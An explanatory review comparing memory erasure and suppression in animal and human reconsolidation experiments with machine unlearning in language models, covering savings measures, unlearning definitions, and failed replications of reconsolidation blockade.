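# Erasing a Learned Capability or Only Suppressing It: Evidence from Memory Reconsolidation and Neural Networks

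## What it means to erase a memory or a capability

Erasing a memory means destroying the lasting physical change in the brain that stores it. Erasing a capability from a neural network means destroying whatever in the network produced it. Suppression stops the behaviour but leaves its stored basis in place, so the right procedure can bring the behaviour back. A rat that has learned to freeze at a tone may stop freezing, and a language model that used to answer questions about dangerous viruses may stop answering them, but the missing behaviour alone doesn't show whether the memory or capability was erased or only suppressed.

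*Forgetting, Reminding, and Remembering*, a paper on lost spatial memory, quotes an early discussion of retrograde amnesia, the loss of memories from before a brain injury. According to that discussion, the injury might have erased the record, or the record might survive while associations could no longer revive it. The passage ends, "We are not in a position to decide between these two hypotheses." Neuroscientists have since tried to decide, most directly by reminding an animal of something it learned and then disrupting the process by which the brain stores it again. Machine-learning researchers face the same question when they try to remove private data or hazardous knowledge from a trained model.

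### How a brain stores a memory

Experiments on fear usually begin with conditioning. An experimenter plays a tone, follows it with an electric shock, and repeats the pairing until the rat freezes at the tone alone, making no movement except to breathe. In *Engram neurons*, Guskjolen and Cembrowski (2023) divide such a memory into the stages of encoding, consolidation, retrieval and forgetting.

During encoding, a subset of neurons begins to store the memory, mainly those that are most excitable at the time. Consolidation begins over the next few hours, as these cells switch on genes and make proteins that strengthen the synapses through which they signal to each other. A drug that blocks protein synthesis soon after learning can prevent a lasting memory from forming. Over weeks, the memory also comes to depend less on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, and more on the prefrontal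 cortex. At retrieval, a cue such as the tone activates many of the same cells again. Silencing those cells disrupts recall, and activating them artificially can produce part of the remembered behaviour without a cue.

These steps leave behind a lasting change called the memory trace, or engram. Poo, Pignatelli and colleagues (2016), in *What is memory?*, report a clear consensus that the engram lies in particular assemblies of synapses. Guskjolen and Cembrowski more cautiously describe it as still a hypothetical construct in many ways.

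If the experimenter now plays the tone many times without the shock, the freezing fades, which is called extinction. *The computational nature of memory modification* reports wide agreement that extinction is not literal unlearning, because the fear returns after a delay (spontaneous recovery), after a shock on its own (reinstatement), and when the tone is played somewhere other than the place of extinction (renewal). Extinction therefore seems to add a second memory that interferes with the expression of the first, as *Age-specific sex effects in extinction of conditioned fear in rodents* describes it. An influential earlier theory, the Rescorla-Wagner model, treated extinction as unlearning. It represents the memory as a single number V, the strength of the link between tone and shock. Each trial changes V by αβ(λ − V), where α and β set the speed of learning and λ is the strength that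 the outcome supports. Without a shock λ is 0, so V falls back to where it started.

### How a network stores what it learned

An artificial neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The network turns an input, such as a sentence, into numbers, combines them with the weights layer by layer, and produces an output, such as a probability for each possible next word. The intermediate results, called activations, change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. What the network has learned is stored in the weights and affects the output only through the activations they produce.

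Training sets a network's weights by repeatedly measuring its error on a collection of examples and adjusting each weight in the direction that reduces the error. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) distinguish training from learning, by which they mean lower error on the whole population that the examples came from, including examples the network wasn't trained on.

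Weights correspond loosely to synapses, and activations to the firing of neurons. But an engineer can copy every weight in a network exactly, and can train a second network from the same starting point on different data, while nobody can do either with a rat's brain.

### Storage failure and retrieval failure

A memory that no longer shows in behaviour may be unavailable, because its trace has degraded, or inaccessible, because the trace exists but the cue does not retrieve it. Guskjolen and Cembrowski call the first a storage deficit and the second a retrieval deficit, and they define forgetting by behaviour alone so that calling a memory forgotten does not imply either cause. Researchers still disagree about which is typical. *Default mode network connectivity predicts individual differences in long-term forgetting* favours storage degradation in people, whereas *Natural forgetting reversibly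 modulates engram expression* emphasises retrieval.

Language models can fail to store a fact, or fail to recall one they have stored, even when nobody has tried to make them forget it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check storage, they gave a model the original passage up to the missing name, or the same passage ending in a question, and counted the fact as encoded if the model was right more than half the time on either task. To check recall, they removed the passage and asked four questions, two in each direction, such as which club hosted the first gig by the band Oasis and which band played its first gig at that club. The model had to pass all four. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33 percent when they had to answer without reasoning first.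 Letting models reason before answering recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly.

These tests are better at showing that a fact is stored than that it is absent. One success in a favourable context is good evidence that the fact is in the weights, but after a failure, some other context might still have worked. A model may also succeed by inferring or guessing a fact it never stored, which is why Calderon and colleagues kept reasoning out of their storage tests.

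An isolated fact usually can't be worked out from other knowledge, but an answer that depends on a capability often can. Someone who knows algebra can solve an equation they have never seen, but no general skill will tell them a stranger's birthday. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, traced this difference to training data. For two models, they estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had raised or lowered the probability of the model's answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The 500 most influential documents for a factual question included its answer in 55 percent of cases for the smaller model and 30 percent for the larger, but those for a mathematical question almost never did. The documents that influenced the mathematical answers often demonstrated a procedure, such as how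 to calculate a slope, and a document that helped with one slope problem tended to help with others.

The study covers only three simple kinds of mathematics and a sample of the training data, so the contrast may be less sharp elsewhere. Still, it makes a lost capability harder to interpret than a lost fact. A model that lost a stored recipe for a chemical but kept its general knowledge of chemistry might reconstruct much of the recipe, and this would not show that the recipe had survived.

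### Three standards of erasure

The strength of a claim of erasure depends on which tests the altered system has to withstand. The weakest standard requires only that the memory or capability not appear under ordinary tests. For example, the rat does not freeze at the tone, or the model fails the usual questions. Extinction and training a model to refuse both meet this standard.

A stronger standard requires that the memory or capability not return under a stated set of tests and a stated budget. For a rat, the tests might be a month's wait, a shock on its own and a change of cage. For a model, they might be reworded questions, prompts designed to get round a refusal, and further training on related material. The budget is the number of attempts, examples or training steps allowed. Without one, the standard is meaningless, because even a system that never had a capability can acquire it with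 enough training. If the budget is very small, almost any suppression will meet the standard.

By the strongest standard, a memory is erased only if the system is no different from one that never learned it. Liu, Wu and colleagues made this comparison in the worm *C. elegans* in *Forgetting generates a novel state that is reactivatable* (2022). They taught worms to avoid the smell of a bacterium that made them sick, and an hour later the worms had forgotten. According to Harvard Gazette's *Forgetting, fast and slow* (2022), the neural activity and gene expression of these worms matched neither untrained worms nor freshly trained ones. Retraining them took about three minutes, compared with three to four hours for the original training. This faster relearning links the difference to the memory, since the difference alone could be an unrelated after-effect of training.

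For networks the strongest standard has a mathematical form. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so the same data can yield many slightly different models, and the comparison has to be between two probability distributions. Let R be any set of possible models. The definition that Triantafillou and colleagues quote requires that

Pr[retrained model is in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[altered model is in R] + δ,

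and that the same holds with the two models swapped. Here the retrained model is one trained from scratch without the unwanted data. If ε and δ are both 0, the distributions are identical. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, neither probability can exceed the other by more than about 10.5 percent.

### Savings

Relearning speed is a rougher but far more practical measure. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced it in 1885, using lists of nonsense syllables that he memorised, forgot and memorised again. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, give his formula for savings as (L − Lt)/L, where L is the time he took to learn a list and Lt is the time he took to relearn it after a delay t. Someone who relearns a list in half the original time has savings of 0.5.

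For judging erasure, a better yardstick is a comparable learner that never had the material:

S = 1 − (relearning effort / effort of the never-trained reference)

Suppose an altered model regains a skill after 50 training steps, while a comparable model that never had the skill needs 1,000. Then S = 1 − 50/1,000 = 0.95. Erasure requires an S of about 0, meaning the earlier training gives no head start. A negative S means the altered model learns more slowly than the reference, perhaps because the intervention damaged it. For the worms, three minutes against three to four hours gives an S of roughly 0.98 to 0.99.

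The choice of baseline matters because learners get better at learning, one of the reasons Murre and Chessa list for psychologists abandoning Ebbinghaus's measure. Suppose the model in the invented case first needed 5,000 steps to learn the skill, when it could do little else, and now needs 1,000 to relearn it. Ebbinghaus's formula gives savings of 0.8, as if most of the skill had survived. But the reference also needs 1,000 steps, so savings measured against it are 0.

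Values of S between 0 and 1 need careful interpretation. Murre and Chessa prove that Ebbinghaus's savings equal the surviving fraction of a memory's strength if strength grows in proportion to study time. If a fraction f survives, relearning the rest takes (1 − f)L, so the formula gives f. Ebbinghaus's results fit this assumption well. His relearning time after a day fell almost linearly with the number of earlier repetitions, from 1,270 seconds with none to 454 seconds with 64. Networks often learn less evenly. Some fit their training examples perfectly but do badly on new ones for a long time before they improve, a pattern known as grokking. With a learning curve like that, an S of 0.5 does not mean that half the capability survived.

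We also can't tell from a high S what survived. Relearning could be fast because the trace is intact and only needs unlocking, or because leftover fragments make a new trace quicker to build. Poo and colleagues describe one physical candidate for what survives. When experimenters closed one eye of a young mouse for a few days, its visual cortex adapted and grew new dendritic spines, the tiny protrusions that carry synapses. The cortex went back to normal once the eye reopened, but the spines persisted. After a second closure much later in life, the cortex adapted quickly without growing more spines.

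Rosiles, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Transcriptional Analysis of Savings Memory Suggests Forgetting is Due to Retrieval Failure*, tried to separate the two explanations in the sea slug *Aplysia*. They reasoned that rebuilding a trace should switch on the same genes as building it the first time. A week after a series of shocks, when the slugs' heightened withdrawal reflex had faded, a brief reminder brought it back for at least a day. The changes in gene expression after the reminder were almost uncorrelated with those after new learning (r = 0.04, 95 percent confidence interval −0.12 to 0.20). The team registered its analysis plan before running the gene analysis, which makes the result more trustworthy than most, though it concerns one simple reflex.

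### What "unlearning" should mean

Machine-learning papers use "unlearning" for interventions that aim at very different standards. In *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, a position paper on large language models, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) want to reserve the term for the strongest standard. They define unlearning as taking a precisely specified part of the training data, the forget set, and producing a model approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without that data.

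Most other methods have names that distinguish them from erasure. Suppression trains a model to assign forbidden answers a lower probability. Obfuscation scrambles its activations on a topic, so that its answers become unreliable. Editing replaces one answer with another without removing the influence of the data behind the old one. Refusal means teaching the model to reply "I don't know." Filters placed around a model don't change its weights.

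They mainly object that many benchmarks count any failure to produce the expected answer as forgetting, so a model that refuses everything can score very well. A model retrained without the forget set would often score worse, because it can learn some of the same information from the remaining data. The definition covers capabilities as well as facts. Suppose a company trains a model on another firm's mathematical reasoning without permission, and the model gets better at mathematics in general. Unlearning would then require the model to lose whatever improvement a model retrained without that data would lack, not just refuse to repeat the copied solutions.

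Retraining a leading model to obtain the reference is often too expensive. Yoon and colleagues reply that the goal stays the same even if it is hard to check, and that researchers can use a stated proxy, such as the last version of the model saved before training on the forget set began.

Triantafillou and colleagues make a similar distinction but assign the names differently. They use "untraining" for removing the influence of particular examples and "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour. In unlearning, the forget set contains only samples of the concept or behaviour, and the reference is a model retrained without any examples of it. If a forget set holds two circles from a collection that contains many, a perfectly untrained model still recognises circles, while a model that has unlearned the concept of a circle does not.

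Both definitions depend on knowing which training data to leave out, and for many capabilities nobody can identify that data. WMDP is a benchmark that tests models for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Yoon and colleagues classify what it measures as capability suppression because no well-defined subset of the training data corresponds to it. Triantafillou and colleagues count the removal of dangerous knowledge as unlearning, but they concede that a more general capability, such as detecting edges in images, may arise from so many different examples that no natural subset exists. They leave such cases out of scope.

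Requiring the retraining definition for a capability of this kind creates two problems. First, the reference becomes arbitrary. A model retrained without virology papers would differ greatly from one retrained without any biology, and either could count as the model that never learned the capability. Second, "suppression" becomes too broad. It would include both a habit of refusal that users can bypass by rewording a question and a change so deep that relearning takes as long as learning from scratch. Recovery tests with a stated budget can distinguish these cases without a list of source documents. Where developers can filter a subject out of the training data, they can also build an approximate reference, as some have done, provided they state where they drew the boundary.

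## Experiments that disrupt a memory after reactivating it

In *Fear memories require protein synthesis in the amygdala for reconsolidation after retrieval*, Nader, Schafe and LeDoux (2000) found that a reminder could make a consolidated memory vulnerable to disruption again. Neuroscientists had long assumed that consolidation fixed a memory permanently, so that blocking protein synthesis a day after learning would be too late to disrupt it. Most later experiments follow the 2000 study's design.

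### The standard design

*Molecular Mechanisms of Reconsolidation-Dependent Memory Updating* (Bellfy and Kwapis, 2020) describes an experiment in which researchers trained rats to fear a tone by pairing it with a foot shock. The next day, they put the rats in an unfamiliar chamber and played the tone without the shock, as a reminder. Immediately afterwards, they gave some rats an infusion of anisomycin, which blocks protein synthesis, into the basolateral amygdala, a region that many researchers believe stores fear memories. Other rats received an infusion without the drug. A day later, when anisomycin should no longer have affected behaviour directly, the researchers played the tone again. The rats that had received anisomycin froze much less than the others.

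Rats that received anisomycin without a reminder still feared the tone, so the drug had not damaged the amygdala or destroyed whatever was stored there. An infusion six hours after the reminder also had no effect, which suggests that the vulnerability is temporary. In *The surprising subtleties of changing fear memory*, Kindt (2018) notes that the treated rats still showed their fear four hours after the reminder and that it faded only by the next day. A drug that directly interfered with recall or movement should have had an effect sooner, so the delay fits a failure to store the memory again. The effect was the same whether the reminder came 1 day or 14 days after training.

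These experiments show that the loss depends on the reminder and its timing, but the trace could still exist and just be harder to retrieve. Schroyens, Beckers and Luyten (2022), in *Appraising reconsolidation theory and its empirical validation*, therefore call the observed loss "reminder-dependent amnesia", a term that doesn't imply any particular cause. The leading explanation is reconsolidation blockade, in which the reminder destabilises the trace and the drug stops the brain from storing it again.

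Misanin and colleagues had produced the same kind of amnesia in 1968 with a much cruder intervention. As Beckers and Kindt (2017) describe in *Memory Reconsolidation Interference as an Emerging Treatment for Emotional Disorders*, Misanin's team taught rats to fear a sound, played it once the next day, and immediately gave the rats an electroconvulsive shock, a current through the brain strong enough to cause a seizure. On the third day the rats showed no sign of fear. The review *Memory reconsolidation in aversive and appetitive settings* reports that the same shock a day after training did not impair the memory when the sound was not played.

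A seizure disturbs the whole brain, though, and in some of the early follow-up experiments the amnesia was short-lived or reversible. The work provoked a long debate about consolidation, but most researchers had stopped paying attention to it by 2000. Nader and colleagues revived interest in it by showing that one drug in one small brain region was enough to disrupt a reactivated memory.

### Propranolol in rats and people

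Anisomycin is too toxic for people, so researchers turned to propranolol, a common drug for high blood pressure that blocks the β-adrenergic receptors through which noradrenaline acts on cells. In *Blockade of reconsolidation but not consolidation of auditory fear conditioning*, Debiec and LeDoux (2004) played rats a single tone the day after training and then injected them with propranolol. Two days later, these rats froze less than rats injected with saline. Propranolol without the reminder tone did not have this effect. Infusing the drug directly into the lateral amygdala also worked, but infusing it 2 millimetres above did not, which ties the effect to that region. Beckers and Kindt report that amnesia after such infusions could last several weeks.

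In the same experiments, propranolol given immediately after the original training did not weaken the memory, which is harder to explain. The usual account is that blocking β-adrenergic receptors prevents the protein synthesis that lasting changes at synapses require, but then propranolol should have disrupted consolidation too. Either storing a memory again differs from storing it the first time, or propranolol affects the reactivated memory in some other way.

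The first human experiment, which Kindt and colleagues published in 2009, took three days. On the first day, volunteers saw two cues and received a mild shock with one of them. On the second, they took propranolol or a placebo, without knowing which, and then saw the shock cue once without a shock. On the third, the experimenters measured how strongly the volunteers startled at a sudden noise, because fear makes people startle more. The placebo group startled more during the shock cue than during the safe one, but the propranolol group showed no difference. Another group, which took propranolol but did not see the shock cue on the second day, still startled more during that cue on the third.

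The volunteers still knew which cue had come with the shock. In later experiments their skin conductance, a measure of sweating that tends to follow what people expect, also still differed between the two cues. So even on the most favourable reading, the treatment removed only one emotional response to the event, not the memory of it. Kindt, whose laboratory ran these experiments, reports that the startle response remained absent for up to a month and that the usual methods for bringing back an extinguished fear failed to restore it. Nadolol, a similar drug that does not enter the brain, had no effect.

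### Extinction after a reminder

In 2009, Monfils and colleagues tried to change a reactivated fear memory without drugs. They gave rats one reminder, waited briefly, and then began ordinary extinction training. They reasoned that if the reminder had destabilised the memory, learning that the tone was now harmless might alter that memory directly instead of adding a competing one. The fear returned less than it does after ordinary extinction. Schiller and colleagues reported a similar result in people in 2010, and a year later a shock on its own still did not bring back the fear. Without the reminder, or when training began after the memory should have restabilised, extinction worked just as well at first but the fear came back.

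This version has a weaker record than the drug experiments. Beckers and Kindt list both successes and failures in animals and people, including some studies in which the reminder worsened the outcome, and a direct replication of Schiller's experiment later failed. They also describe a 2013 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a reminder shortly after extinction training reduced later fear about as well as one shortly before it. A reminder given afterwards can't have made the memory modifiable during the training, so at least some of the benefit may come from stronger extinction.

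### Destabilisation and restabilisation

According to the theory, a memory trace destabilises after a reminder and then restabilises over the next few hours. Bellfy and Kwapis describe destabilisation as dependent on breaking down proteins and restabilisation as dependent on making new ones.

Most of the proposed mechanisms operate at synapses that use the transmitter glutamate. AMPA receptors carry much of the ordinary signal there, so a synapse with more of them on its surface is stronger. NMDA receptors help start lasting changes in strength. Rossato, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *CaMKII modulates memory destabilization*, summarise the sequence for rats' memories of objects. An unexpected object activates NMDA receptors that contain the GluN2B subunit, and synapses in the hippocampus weaken briefly. These synapses strengthen again during restabilisation as neurons move more AMPA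 receptors into them.

Like consolidation, restabilisation requires neurons to switch on genes. The ERK pathway, a chain of enzymes that carries signals to the cell nucleus, can trigger this. Ludwig, Dalferth and colleagues (2026), in *MAPK/ERK pathway is necessary to the reconsolidation of fear memory*, gave rats three shocks in a chamber and returned them to it for three minutes the next day as a reminder. They then infused the hippocampus with a drug that blocks the pathway. Rats of both sexes froze less the following day if they received the drug immediately or three hours after the reminder, but not if they received it six hours after. Each group had 9 to 12 rats.

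If there are two stages, preventing the first should protect a memory from a drug that disrupts the second. Rossato and colleagues tested this by letting rats explore two objects, A and B. The next day the rats explored A beside a new object, C, and a day later, A beside another new object, D. Rats prefer novelty, so a rat that remembers A spends more time on D. Infusing anisomycin into the hippocampus after the second session abolished this preference.

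In another group, the experimenters blocked CaMKII, an enzyme that works closely with GluN2B-containing receptors, 20 minutes before the second session. Anisomycin then no longer made the rats forget A. When they blocked CaMKII after the session, together with anisomycin, the rats forgot A as before. Blocking the enzyme did not impair recall, so it did not protect the memory by preventing the rats from remembering A during the reminder. The simplest interpretation is that CaMKII helps to destabilise the memory but is not needed to store it again.

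### The PKMζ experiments

The same approach can help settle what a particular molecule does. PKMζ (protein kinase M zeta) is an enzyme that stays active without a continuing signal and helps keep AMPA receptors at the synapse. Some researchers have proposed that it maintains long-term memories, partly because ZIP, a PKMζ blocker, can cause amnesia long after training. But if PKMζ matters only while the brain is storing a reactivated memory again, ZIP should leave intact any memories that haven't been reactivated.

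De Oliveira, Rossato and colleagues (2025), in *PKMζ drives spatial memory reconsolidation but not maintenance*, tested this in the Morris water maze, a round pool with an escape platform hidden just below the surface. Rats learned where the platform was from landmarks around the room, in eight trials a day for seven days. A day later, as a reminder, the experimenters let each rat search for 60 seconds with the platform removed. Five minutes after that, they infused one of three substances into the hippocampus: ZIP, an inactive scrambled version of ZIP, or saline. Each group had 9 to 11 rats.

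During the reminder, all three groups spent more time in the quarter of the pool where the platform had been than the 25 percent expected by chance. The next day, all but the ZIP group still did. In a separate experiment with seven rats per group, the effect was still there after a week. ZIP had no effect when given without the reminder, six hours after it, or with a reminder in which the platform was in its usual place.

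ZIP affects other molecules too, and it can impair synaptic changes even in mice that lack PKMζ. De Oliveira and colleagues therefore used a tenth of the usual dose. They also used short strands of genetic material to reduce cells' production of PKMζ, and this too caused amnesia, while a blocker of a closely related enzyme did not.

They then tried to prevent the amnesia by stopping destabilisation. Twenty minutes before the reminder, they blocked either GluN2B-containing receptors or the proteasome, which breaks down unwanted proteins in cells. The rats searched normally during the reminder, and ZIP given afterwards no longer caused amnesia. A drug that stops neurons from withdrawing AMPA receptors from their surface also prevented the amnesia. Together, these results suggest that a surprising reminder leads to protein breakdown and the withdrawal of AMPA receptors, and that PKMζ is then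 needed to restore the synapse.

De Oliveira and colleagues conclude that spatial memory in this task needs PKMζ for reconsolidation but not for maintenance. They suggest that an earlier study found amnesia without a deliberate reminder because the researchers gave ZIP before the memory test, which may itself have reactivated the memory while the drug was present. This is plausible, but they also suggest that cues nobody notices could reactivate even an apparently resting memory. Unless someone can detect such hidden reactivation independently, it could explain away almost any evidence that a resting memory needs PKMζ.

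The experiments provide good evidence that ZIP's effect depends on what happened during the reminder, but much weaker evidence of erasure. In three of the later experiments, the treated rats' time in the target quarter still differed significantly from chance, so they did not always behave like rats that had never learned the task. The longest wait before a test was a week, and de Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out a long but temporary deficit in performance.

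Extinction could also account for some of the pattern, and the experiments don't rule this out. A rat that searches for the missing platform learns that it has gone. If ZIP somehow strengthened this new learning, the drug would have no effect after a trial with the platform in place, and blocking NMDA receptors beforehand might protect the old behaviour by preventing the new learning.

### When a reminder fails to destabilise a memory

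Many reminders do not make a memory vulnerable. Researchers explain these failures by boundary conditions, and the proposed conditions often conflict.

Kindt reports evidence that older memories are harder to disrupt, as do Bellfy and Kwapis, but there is no single age at which memories become resistant. Nader and colleagues caused amnesia for memories 14 days old as well as one day old, and ZIP disrupted a spatial memory 7 days old. Kindt also cites experiments in which a reminder that was longer or included something new destabilised memories that had seemed too old to disrupt.

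A fear memory from a single pairing of tone and shock can undergo reconsolidation, but memories from intense shocks, or from training continued until learning levels off, often resist it, according to *Noradrenergic projections from the locus coeruleus to the amygdala*. Ludwig and colleagues cite an experiment in which a blocker of the ERK pathway, combined with a surprising reminder, disrupted a weak fear memory. Disrupting a strong one also required D-cycloserine, which enhances the action of NMDA receptors. The amount of training can't be the whole explanation, because the rats in the water maze had 56 trials, yet one minute without the platform made their memory vulnerable.

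Many researchers now think that a reminder makes a memory open to disruption only if it differs from what the animal expects, a difference known as prediction error. The reminder in the original experiment differed in two ways, with a new chamber and no shock. In the water maze, ZIP disrupted the memory only when the platform was missing. Bellfy and Kwapis describe an object experiment in which anisomycin caused amnesia after rats met a new object but not after they met only familiar ones.

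Too much surprise can also prevent the effect. Repeated or prolonged exposure begins extinction. Kindt describes rodent experiments in which amnesia-inducing drugs have no effect during a stage between reconsolidation and extinction, called limbo. In people, the opportunity to disrupt the memory could pass before any physical sign of extinction appeared.

**Length of the reminder.** If reconsolidation and extinction exclude each other, a short reminder should destabilise the fear memory and a long one should not. Some experiments fit this prediction. After extinction of a learned taste aversion, anisomycin blocked storage of the extinction memory, so the original aversion persisted. But *Intra-amygdala anisomycin blocks the reconsolidation of briefly reactivated or extinguished auditory fear*, by LeDoux, Duvarci and Nader, compared a 30-second reminder with 600 seconds of extinction and found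 that anisomycin reduced later freezing after both. The three-minute reminder that Ludwig and colleagues used also destabilised the memory, though they tested fear of a place rather than a tone. What counts as a short reminder may depend on the task.

Conditions this flexible make the theory hard to refute. If a drug fails to cause amnesia after a reminder, researchers can still say that the memory would have destabilised had it been newer or weaker, or had the reminder been less predictable or shorter. Schroyens and colleagues argue that such additions form a protective belt around the theory's central claim. As Kindt points out, experimenters have usually inferred a boundary from the failure of one particular reminder, and some researchers doubt that true boundaries exist.

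A measure of destabilisation that does not depend on later amnesia would help. Kindt notes that in animal studies, researchers have inferred even prediction error from the memory change it was supposed to explain. Kindt's group instead asked human volunteers how strongly they expected a shock. Propranolol reduced the startle response only when the reminder had changed their later expectations. These ratings allow a definite prediction in people, although they measure surprise and not the state of the memory trace.

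### Seven criteria and two audits

Schroyens and colleagues collected seven criteria that researchers have proposed for inferring from behaviour that reconsolidation was blocked. They also compared two audits of published human studies, by Hardwicke in 2016 and by Elsey and colleagues in 2018, and each audit left out at least one of the seven criteria.

| Criterion | What the experimenter should do | What should happen | Audit that included it |
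|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wait at least a day after training before intervening | The first consolidation is already over | Both |
| B | Compare the reminder and the intervention, together and apart | Only the combination causes the loss | Both |
| C | Intervene after the reminder | The intervention cannot have altered the reminder itself | Hardwicke |
| D | Vary the delay between reminder and intervention | A late intervention has no effect | Both |
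| E | Test memory soon afterwards and again later | Memory is intact at first and impaired later | Both |
| F | Test a memory that the reminder did not reactivate | That memory is unaffected | Elsey and colleagues |
| G | Wait longer and use recovery tests | The lost response does not return | Hardwicke |

Estimates of how long the vulnerable period in D lasts range from one to six hours. E does not apply to extinction after a reminder, which should reduce fear straight away.

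None of the 168 studies Hardwicke audited met all the audit's criteria. Elsey and colleagues, using their own list, found that only 2 of 91 studies had assessed every criterion, whether or not they met it. Both audits found studies that had tested a criterion and obtained a result inconsistent with reconsolidation. Schroyens and colleagues knew of no comparable audit of animal research, so these figures are weak evidence of how often rat experiments meet the same standard.

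The experiments with anisomycin in the amygdala meet A to E. The PKMζ study does well on A, B and D. It also does well on C for ZIP, but not for the genetic strands, which the experimenters had to give before the reminder. The study did not test the memory within hours of the infusion or compare it with a second memory, and its only test for recovery was a week's wait. The first human propranolol experiment does not meet C because the volunteers took the drug before the reminder. Kindt's group later obtained the effect with propranolol given after the reminder, and reported that memories they had not reactivated were unaffected.

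Researchers disagree most about G, the requirement that the loss be lasting. Hardwicke treated it as necessary for a reconsolidation account, and it is surely necessary for claiming that the intervention erased the memory. Elsey and colleagues left it out because an intervention might disrupt only part of a trace, so some of the response could return. That is possible, but a partly disrupted trace would then look much the same in behaviour as an intact trace that the animal temporarily can't retrieve.

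## Attempts to replicate reconsolidation blockade

Whether a lost response stays lost matters only if researchers can reliably produce the loss. A group at KU Leuven in Belgium expected this to be easy when they began studying reminder-dependent amnesia in rats. Many papers had reported large effects with a variety of drugs, and almost none had reported a failure under standard conditions. But most of the group's experiments failed, and other researchers have since reported failures in mice and people.

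### Fear of a tone

Luyten, Schnell and colleagues (2021), in *Lack of drug-induced post-retrieval amnesia for auditory fear memories in rats*, report seven experiments on male rats. Following the standard design, they paired a tone with a shock one or three times and played a single reminder tone the next day. They injected a drug or an inactive solution within a couple of minutes after the reminder (or, in one propranolol experiment, shortly before it) and tested the rats a day or two later. They registered their designs and analyses before collecting data, and the person who scored the freezing did not know which rats had received a drug.

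| Drug | Dose (mg per kg) | Experiments | Rats per drug group | Rats per control group | Bayes factor against amnesia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propranolol | 10 | 4 | 5 to 8 | 6 to 8 | 1.09 to 3.45 |
| Rapamycin | 20 or 40 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 4.59 and 3.13 |
| Anisomycin | 150 | 1 (shared) | 10 | 12 (shared) | 1.75 |
| Cycloheximide | 1.5 | 1 (shared) | 14 | 12 (shared) | 4.83 |

Rapamycin and cycloheximide, like anisomycin, interfere with protein synthesis. None of the four drugs significantly reduced later freezing. The Bayes factors compare how well two hypotheses predict the results:

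BF = P(results | the drug causes no amnesia) / P(results | the drug reduces later freezing)

Most of the individual Bayes factors are weak evidence, and 1.09 is practically no evidence either way. Combined, the eight comparisons gave a Bayes factor of 9.93 in favour of no effect. A reader who first thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now be about 91 percent confident that there was no effect, while one who started with odds of ten to one in favour of amnesia, as the earlier literature might seem to justify, should now be undecided.

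A null result means little if the drug was inactive. Rats that received rapamycin, anisomycin or cycloheximide gained less weight than controls. Propranolol reduced freezing while it was in the body, although the effect was significant only in a later experiment with 55 rats. These effects show that the drugs were active, but not that they could stop the brain from storing a memory.

To test that, the group gave 12 rats cycloheximide immediately after the original training, when it should have prevented consolidation and reduced freezing the next day, but these rats froze more than the 12 controls. In a smaller test, six rats received cycloheximide after extinction training and six did not. As predicted, when the tone first sounded the next day, the treated rats froze as though they had not stored the extinction, while the untreated rats had retained it.

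Luyten and colleagues take the second test as evidence that their dose could disrupt consolidation. But cycloheximide increased freezing in both tests, so it could have somehow strengthened the rats' fear of the tone without causing any amnesia. They argue against a general effect on freezing because treated rats did not freeze more before the tone, or when they had received the drug after a reminder. Even so, the only direct evidence that this dose disrupted a memory comes from 12 rats.

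This weakens the null results for the protein-synthesis blockers. The experiment with anisomycin and cycloheximide copied the behavioural procedure of Nader, Schafe and LeDoux, but the Leuven group injected the drugs under the skin, while the original team infused anisomycin into the amygdala. Too little of the drug may therefore have reached the right cells. The propranolol results are less affected, because propranolol did not disrupt consolidation in Debiec and LeDoux's experiments either, and one of the Leuven experiments repeated theirs exactly. However, that replication had only 14 rats, and its Bayes factor was 3.45.

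### Fear of a place

The same laboratory tried to reproduce amnesia for contextual fear, a rat's fear of the chamber where it received shocks. It used midazolam, a sedative that enhances the action of the inhibitory transmitter GABA. In *Reactivation-Dependent Amnesia for Contextual Fear Memories*, Schroyens, Sigwald and colleagues (2021) list seven attempts to follow published midazolam experiments as closely as possible. As a reminder, the rats spent two to five minutes back in the chamber without a shock. They then received midazolam or saline.

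| Original experimenter | Original laboratory | Total rats in each experiment | Amnesia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 20 and 19 | Yes, both times |
| Yes | No | 12 and 15 | No |
| No | Yes | 16 | No |
| No | No | 12 and 12 | No |

The original experimenter, who had since joined the Leuven group, could reproduce the effect in the original laboratory with rats from the local supplier, but not elsewhere. Another researcher could not reproduce it in the original laboratory. Perhaps the effect depends on a combination of animals, surroundings and handling that nobody recorded. There were only seven experiments, all small, so chance could also have contributed to the pattern.

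The failed replications are less conclusive than they look. Schroyens and colleagues calculated that six of the seven experiments had at least an 87 percent chance of detecting the effect, assuming it was as large as in the published work. An experiment with two groups of six rats has an 87 percent chance of detecting a difference of 1.71 standard deviations, but only a little over a one-in-three chance if the true difference is 0.8 standard deviations.

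The group's combined results are harder to dismiss. Across 27 midazolam comparisons with 324 rats in total, including the two successes, the average Hedges' g was 0.04. Hedges' g is the difference between group means in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. Of 33 comparable results from other laboratories, 28 were significant and 20 had a g above 2.

### Looking for missing results

Researchers may not write up experiments that find no effect, and journals may reject the papers if they do. To test whether this had distorted the literature, Schroyens and colleagues carried out a registered report, in which a journal agrees to publish a study before the researchers obtain its results. They had already analysed the midazolam papers as a pilot.

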